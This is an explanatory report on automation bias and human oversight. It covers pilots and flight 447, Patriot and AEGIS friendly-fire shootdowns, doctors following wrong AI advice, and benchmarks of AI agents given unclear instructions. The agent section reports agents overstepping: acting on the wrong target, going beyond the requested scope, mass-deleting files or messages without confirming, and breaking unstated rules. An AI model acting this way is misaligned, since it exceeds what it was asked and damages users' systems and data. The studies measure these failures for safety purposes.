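A 1971 experiment suggested that the manual skill and the knowledge Bainbridge wrote about fade at different rates. Pilots who stopped flying for four months could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out their orders but offered no advice.

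The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet when flying that way the group strayed from just one of 48 assigned courses during arrival. They missed more speed and altitude targets than when flying on autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach.

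The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

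In the simulator experiment, pilots faced an airspeed fault resembling flight 447's. Nearly all of them worked out what was wrong, but only after coming close to a stall, and half set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, the step the Air France crew missed, though pilots in an experiment presumably expected something to go wrong.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills unless they follow along while the automation works. That is a reasonable guess, but the study included only 16 pilots. It also had no earlier scores for them, so it can't show how much anyone had declined.

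If the pattern is right, telling pilots to fly by hand more often addresses only part of the problem. It would help most with handling the aircraft in unfamiliar conditions, such as high altitude, where the Air France copilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop. It would help less with making sense of contradictory instruments, the skill that failed on all three fatal flights.

### New training, new probes and unfinished design changes

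In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session on lost airspeed readings, high-altitude flight without the usual protections, and approaches to a stall. Airbus recommended similar high-altitude practice to airlines that September. The BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to require regular hand-flying and stall-recovery exercises, including at high altitude, and to build surprise into training. The FAA drew up non-binding guidance with similar aims, recommending realistic scenarios and practice at responding when startled.

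Manufacturers, airlines and authorities had also written a guide to upset recovery, which means regaining control of an aircraft that has gone well outside its normal attitude or speed. They had updated it in 2008, before flight 447, but its good advice had not reached the copilots in a form they could use.

The BEA lists these measures but gives no results for them. The closest evidence comes from Casner and colleagues. Seven of their pilots said that their airline's refresher courses at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and those seven did no better than the others with any of the three faults. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would also explain why the Air France crew's recent exercise did not help them. Training pilots on failures they don't expect might work better, but this result is not evidence that it would.

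Changes to the aircraft were more direct. Within eleven days of the crash, Air France replaced its remaining probes of the type used on flight 447. EASA then banned that type from the A330 and A340 and allowed at most one probe of the successor type on each aircraft. It also began requiring probes on new designs to work in ice crystals, which the old certification tests had not properly represented. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing developed an MCAS update with extra layers of protection.

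Regulators were slower to change what the crew sees. In 2012, the BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning that would tell pilots what the computers had detected. According to the NTSB, that recommendation was closed in February 2019 with the response rated "partially adequate". A month later, the Ethiopian crew faced several alerts from a single fault, none of which identified the fault.

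### What training can't make up for

Training has advantages over redesign. An airline can start it within weeks, and pilots who understand high-altitude flight or habitually cross-check their instruments may cope with faults that engineers did not foresee and so could not fix.

But there is a limit to how far training can reduce the share of failures that the crew misses. If comparing two sensors makes a false activation a hundred times rarer, training would have to make crews a hundred times less likely to mishandle one to match that. Pilots get a real stall warning a few times in a career at most, and a simulator can't easily reproduce the shock.

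The BEA identified a deeper problem with relying on the crew, which is that each step of the expected response depends on the one before it. Designers expected pilots to steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then find the right procedure. On flight 447 the pilots lost control first, which made diagnosis much harder, and without a diagnosis they never reached the procedure. When one moment of confusion can defeat all three steps, they protect the aircraft little better than a single step would.

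Flight 447 supports the view that people are the main danger more strongly than the MAX crashes do. Its sensor fault was brief and survivable, and the crew would have been safer doing almost nothing. The MAX crews faced software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the Lion Air pilots counteracted it for several minutes. More training is a reasonable response to the errors on Flight 447, provided that cockpit displays also show pilots what has failed. For the MAX, training is a poor substitute for a system that doesn't act on data from one faulty sensor.

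Manufacturers have since proposed relying on fewer pilots. On long flights, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, with automation compensating for the absent pilot. EASA studied the idea and found insufficient evidence that, with current cockpits, such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. More research and new cockpit technology are needed first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

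The second copilot on Flight 447 failed to save the aircraft, but he noticed that it was climbing and told his colleague to descend. The automation would have to do that in his place. A pilot woken in an emergency would be in the same position as the captain, who came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. The captain had to ask what was happening while the aircraft fell at 10,000 feet per minute.

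## People who accept wrong machine advice: Patriot crews and doctors

The drivers in Tempe and in many of the Autopilot crashes missed hazards because they had stopped watching. A supervisor who is watching can still make the mistake of accepting a wrong report from the machine. This happened in Iraq in 2003, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Investigators could explain the crews' decisions, but they couldn't determine how many other crews would have made the same ones. Medical researchers can measure a similar error by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

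### Two friendly aircraft in Iraq

The batteries used Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its task in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

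On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

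The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when only Iraq's mattered |
| Rules of engagement | Too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence |
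| Doctrine and training | Taught crews to fire early and trust the system, with little on false alarms |
| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States |
| Battery's IFF | Lacked the codes for the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used |
| Tornado's IFF | Had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries |
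| Instructions to aircrew | Gave misleading guidance on flying without IFF |

None of these was a mistake by the crew. The US investigation also found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited, but their training had taught them not to wait.

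Commanders reacted by keeping launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. The second shootdown happened while this precaution was in force. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference made a battery report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. A Patriot missile launched, and its own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

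This was a mode error like the one investigators suspected at Strasbourg, because the machine executed the order differently from how the officer understood it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, thought the board was judging with hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

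### Thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and almost certainly stopped them all. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, which sounds like a very low error rate. But it engaged only 11 targets in total:

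share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even rare mistakes make up a large share of the alarms. A crew that sees a threat symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. The Army had trained its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly every symbol would mark a real threat and hesitation would be fatal.

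The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was also unsuited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

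Hawley traces the last problem back decades. Engineers had taken the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting missiles in a nuclear war, and the Army at first told Patriot crews not to use it. The Army came to trust the mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking the airspace had "atrophied". Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper.

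A common argument for human control of weapons is that a person can stop a faulty weapon before it does further damage. For this reason, Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls a person who must authorise each engagement "a natural fail-safe". This did not protect the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot crew believed the symbol. Commanders tried to prevent a repeat, but succeeded only after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Patriot crews launched no more missiles in the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so we don't know whether permission would have come in time to stop one. Hawley thinks it often would not.

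Britain added an IFF check after take-off and decided to modify the Tornado so that a cockpit warning would show every type of IFF failure. The US Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added more oversight of firing decisions. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when they faced situations they had not practised.

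### The Navy's AEGIS

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy's system for defending ships. It finds that the two systems have similar modes, up to firing without human input, but that the Army and Navy use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Army training relied on rote drills. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a target, and a 1991 training manual warned them that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment could malfunction.

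The Navy's approach also failed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The Tornado would have survived if the Patriot crew had doubted their system, but teaching people to distrust machines is not a general remedy, because the airliner would have survived if the Vincennes crew had believed AEGIS.

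Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training shape how far people trust a machine, and that neither service's approach is fail-safe. Their comparison supports those conclusions, but it can't show which approach is safer. It rests on three shootdowns fifteen years apart, by services with different jobs, and doesn't count the times crews decided correctly. The death tolls can't settle the question either, because they depend mostly on how many people were on each aircraft.

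A later accident makes the contrast less clear. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses AEGIS, mistook two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. One jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed a plane length or two behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, when both had been failing for weeks.

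The Gettysburg's captain made the decision, but his information came partly from faulty equipment, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. Putting people in charge of a decision does little good if they can't tell that their information is wrong. Investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given everything available to him, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy relieved him of command, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting AEGIS software. The IFF problem had affected other ships too. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues who speak up.

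### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Experiments can separate the effect of bad advice from everything else that goes wrong in a war. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

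Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got most of these cases wrong. The figures probably exaggerate what happens in hospitals. The AI was fictitious, 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without the AI.

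In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. For very experienced readers, the rate was 63% both with and without AI.

A system can also mislead doctors by giving no warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test cases included unusually many AI errors, but the effect is the same as in the earlier example of the cook who smells burning and waits for the timer.

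Some of this tendency to accept wrong advice may not be specific to machines. In another experiment in the review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Unlike a colleague, though, the same faulty system may advise thousands of doctors.

### How good the advice has to be

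Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right:

accuracy with advice = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of advice that is right, r is the doctor's accuracy when the advice is right, and w is the doctor's accuracy when the advice is wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, r was 79.7% and w was 19.8%. They would average 62% accuracy with a system that is right 70% of the time, and 77% with one that is right 95% of the time.

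Suppose they would score 70% alone, a figure invented for the example. The advice then helps only if

p > (70 − 19.8) ÷ (79.7 − 19.8) = 84%

Doctors with the same tendency to follow bad advice would therefore gain from a good system and lose from a mediocre one. The formula treats w as fixed, which is probably too generous, because Bainbridge's argument suggests that doctors would catch fewer errors as errors became rarer.

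Large trials show that the gain can be real. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which can indicate missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were equally likely to get a correct all-clear. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

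AI also helped in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer.

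Dratsch's experiment measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while these trials averaged over all cases, so their results don't contradict each other. A hospital that doesn't know how often its system is right can't tell which result to expect. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one patient at a time and had no practical way to calculate those figures. The people who put the model into use without testing it made the main error.

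### Doctors with language models

Language models give a whole diagnosis with reasons, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. Sánchez found one randomised trial that gave doctors deliberately faulty advice of this kind. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group received suggestions with clinically significant errors in half its cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. The course did not fully protect the doctors, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

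*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. They would presumably have done better to ignore the wrong advice, but it wasn't labelled as wrong.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, against 74% for those with ordinary reference tools. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impression. GPT-4 is well behind current models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*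 notes that a later randomised trial of GPT-4, on patient care tasks, found a modest improvement.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A doctor who sees a box around a possible growth can examine the area inside it, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same work as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew could not easily check the symbol they saw. They had no IFF reply and could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery.

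### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Even good advice could do harm later if doctors come to depend on it. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards when working without it. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

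Sánchez calls this an early signal and lists several other possible explanations. The study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have differed from earlier patients. Season or an existing trend could also have played a part, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The finding also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or looked less carefully because they had grown used to a prompt. The difference matters because doctors could regain a habit of attention faster than a lost skill.

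If the drop is real, its cost depends on how often the AI is missing. With a loss of 6 points in examinations without AI and a gain of 8.8 points in those with it, the smaller gain in the two randomised trials, the software would have to be absent from about 60% of examinations before patients did worse overall:

6.0 ÷ (6.0 + 8.8) = 41%, the smallest share of examinations that must have AI to break even

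The figures come from different countries, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that lost skill is a smaller risk in a hospital with dependable software than in one where doctors often have to work without it.

### When the combination loses to one partner

The GPT-4 result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that involved creating something.

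On average, people did better with AI than without it. The loss is relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. One plausible reason for it is that people need to know a task well to tell when to overrule the machine, and those who know it less well overrule it at the wrong times. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so combinations that do worse than the AI alone may now be more common.

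Where that is true, the human check adds errors, which supports the view that people are the greater danger. A hospital could then let the system decide without a specialist reviewing each result, as in a trial that tested 900 diabetes patients for eye disease. The software caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients. But someone first has to show that the AI is better on the hospital's own patients, which the hospitals with the sepsis model had not done.

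### Remedies and the evidence for them

In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing doctors how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these ideas. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither confidence figures nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, so they may persuade a doctor without revealing how the system reached its answer.

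A general warning doesn't seem to be enough, because a doctor can't tell from it which suggestion to reject. In an experiment with chest X-rays, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

Doctors could also record their own judgement before they see the advice. Radiology residents did this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. When they later changed a category, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was trust in the AI. Recording a first judgement shows how the machine influenced the doctor and gives the doctor something to compare the advice with. This practice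 hasn't been shown to prevent errors, and a missile crew with one minute may not have time for it.

After 2003, the Army adopted training on the system's own mistakes, which is more specific than a general course on AI. Evidence for this approach is limited. Crews still made errors in situations they had not practised. Similarly, airline pilots whose courses included puzzling instrument readings did no better with new faults.

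The most promising remedy is to give people a source of information that doesn't depend on the machine they are checking. British investigators thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they could have seen the wider air picture. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can inspect the tissue directly. Without such a source, requiring approval may do little more than add a delay, as happens when users of AI agents approve requests without reading them.

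## AI agents given unclear instructions: what controlled tests found

Patriot crews and doctors had to judge whether a machine's report was right, whereas an AI agent has to work out what a person wants from their instructions. If an instruction is unclear, the agent can ask, stop or act on a guess. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents do each of these, using tasks with a known right answer and changing little except the wording of the instructions.

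### One job in 32 wordings

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench, a test of 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each job on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation. They wrote each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it states the action (four levels), how exactly it identifies the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system (two levels). The files, the tools and the right answer stay the same, so differences in results between wordings show the effect of the instruction.

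One of the jobs is to delete stale branches, which are old side copies of a project's code. These example wordings are invented, but they follow the paper's definitions:

| Instruction | What is unclear |
|---|---|
| Delete the branch login-fix-2023 from the test project. | Nothing |
| Delete the old login branch from the test project. | The target, if two branches concern the login |
| Delete the old one from the test project. | The target, since many branches are old |
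| Deal with the old one in the test project. | The target and the action, which could be deleting or archiving |
| Deal with the old one in the project that runs the live site. | The same, but a mistake could now affect customers |

After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. In a safe success, the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. In a wrong-target run, it changed some other object, such as a colleague's branch. In an overscope run, it did more than the job required, such as deleting every old branch when only one needed removing. A run can be both wrong-target and overscope, and either counts as an overstep. A run in which the agent only asks a question or stops is neither a safe success nor an overstep.

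Ji and colleagues tested three small or mid-range models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Each ran inside a harness, a program that carries out the model's actions, sets its permissions and asks the user for approval. The researchers switched approval off, so nobody could stop a bad command.

### Guessing the target

These are the results for runs in which the agent acted:

| Wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
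|---|---|---|---|
| Target exact | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least clear | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Damage contained | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Damage could spread | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The collapse in safe success is partly built into the test. If a dozen branches fit "the old one", an agent that picks one will usually be wrong. The more telling result is how often agents picked one anyway. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the target was exact, and still in 59.5% when it was least clear. Since every run with an action is either a safe success or an overstep, the share of all runs that overstepped follows:

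overstep rate = share of runs with an action × (1 − safe success among those runs)

This gives 0.709 × 0.321 = 23% with an exact target and 0.595 × 0.914 = 54% with the least clear one.

Agents acted almost as often when the damage could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The difference was small for every combination of model and harness. But the test had only two levels of stakes and conveyed them only through the wording, so a blunter warning might have had more effect.

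The paper's headline figure, that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the overstep rate was between 27.0% and 46.3%:

| Model and harness | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question | Oversteps among runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
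| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

DeepSeek-v4 succeeded safely most often and also overstepped most often, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. Haiku acted in about half. When they acted, the two models overstepped at nearly the same rate, so Haiku overstepped less overall because it acted less often.

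The overscope rate also varied by the kind of job. It was between 14% and 38% of all runs for jobs that change a single object, such as a branch or a stored file. It was 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting often controls many services.

These figures are not accident rates, because a real workplace has approval steps, and an agent there might learn from earlier messages which branch the user means. The scoring also accepts only one action per job, so a defensible alternative may count as a failure. But the mistakes resemble real ones, including the 2026 deletion of a production database at PocketOS, which Ji and colleagues cite.

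### Missing goals and missing rules

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested a wider range of work, including sales reports, scheduling and software repair. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task has a complete version and six in which the goal, the context (details such as which data source to use) or the rules are vague or missing.

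In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the vague version, the instruction is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with no goal includes the file's location and what the agent must not touch, but no request.

The test checks separately whether the agent finished the original task and whether it obeyed the original rules:

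| Instruction | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal or the context was unclear, agents mostly failed to finish but rarely broke a rule. When the rules were unclear, agents finished about as often as they did with clear instructions but broke the rules much more often. A user who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the violations.

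The zero in the last row should be interpreted with care. In a scheduling task, the complete instruction bars the agent from opening protected profiles, and the tool's description says that the tool exposes private data. The version without rules removes both warnings and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that followed its instructions broke a rule it had no way of knowing. The vague version is a fairer test because it still prohibits clearly secret material while describing the protected profile as part of the submission process. With vague rules, agents obeyed the rules in fewer than half of the runs on average.

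AM-Bench also gives some evidence that models that do better with complete instructions don't necessarily do better with unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth of the five models when success rates were averaged over the six unclear versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first on that average. These results don't cover the stronger models released since.

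*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) describes the worst guesses by personal assistants that handle email, messages and files. The agents occasionally took an incomplete instruction in its most extreme sense and deleted large numbers of files or messages without asking or confirming. In other runs, an unclear instruction led an agent to message the wrong person, and it then made the error worse by sending many follow-up emails. Agents were more likely to do harm in scheduled tasks than in tasks a user had just given them, because they tended not to contact the user during scheduled tasks. The researchers were looking for failures, so their examples don't show how common such behaviour is.

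### Naming the target and giving the agent a way to ask

The easiest remedy is for the user to name the exact object. In UnderSpecBench, the overstep rate fell from 54% to 23% when users did this, the largest effect of any change in wording. Almost a third of the actions on an exactly named target still overstepped, though some of the instructions behind them were unclear about what action to take.

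*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues) found that language models correctly inferred 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. Adding all the requirements to the prompt did not consistently help, because the models had trouble following so many at once and some requirements conflicted.

An agent can also ask for missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that leading models could already solve, then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who had the original instruction. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In a set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with complete instructions, 47% with information missing, and 78% when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 solved 100%, 42% and 74% under the same conditions.

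A tool for asking clarifying questions has no effect if the model doesn't use it. In the study's code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91% with the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its score did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On office tasks, the tool raised each model's score by only four to seven points.

Ji and colleagues recommend that harnesses include a built-in tool for asking questions. They suspect that such a tool explains why Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, its developer's own harness, as in OpenCode. But the extra questions did not reduce the harm. The model overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and it had fewer safe successes in Codex. It seems to have asked more often in cases where it would otherwise have stopped or acted correctly. Nobody answered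 the questions in this test, so the results don't show how many of those runs would have ended well.

Agents are also much better at asking about some gaps than others. In UnderSpecBench, they asked more often as the target became less clear. As the action became less clear, Haiku in Claude Code at first asked more often, reaching 63% of runs, but asked in 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues think this is because an agent with an unclear target can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about.

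A missing rule is harder still, because often nothing suggests that a rule exists. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by giving each run that asked a question the success rate of the same agent with complete instructions:

estimated success = successes without a question + share of runs that asked × success with complete instructions

Asking questions would raise an agent's success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the instructions omit the goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% when they omit the rules. Users therefore can't count on an agent's questions to reveal a limit they forgot to mention.

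### Asking at the right time

A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at set points in a task, whether or not they had asked. These are the shares of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts:

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
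|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An input here is something like a file's location. Agents can sometimes find it themselves, so the information stays useful for longer. A goal affects nearly every step, so learning it late means redoing work. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means the first or second action. An agent that is unsure of the goal should ask before it starts.

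Without prompting, the models often asked for clarification late or not at all. In 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A question about whether to delete something is useful only before the deletion.

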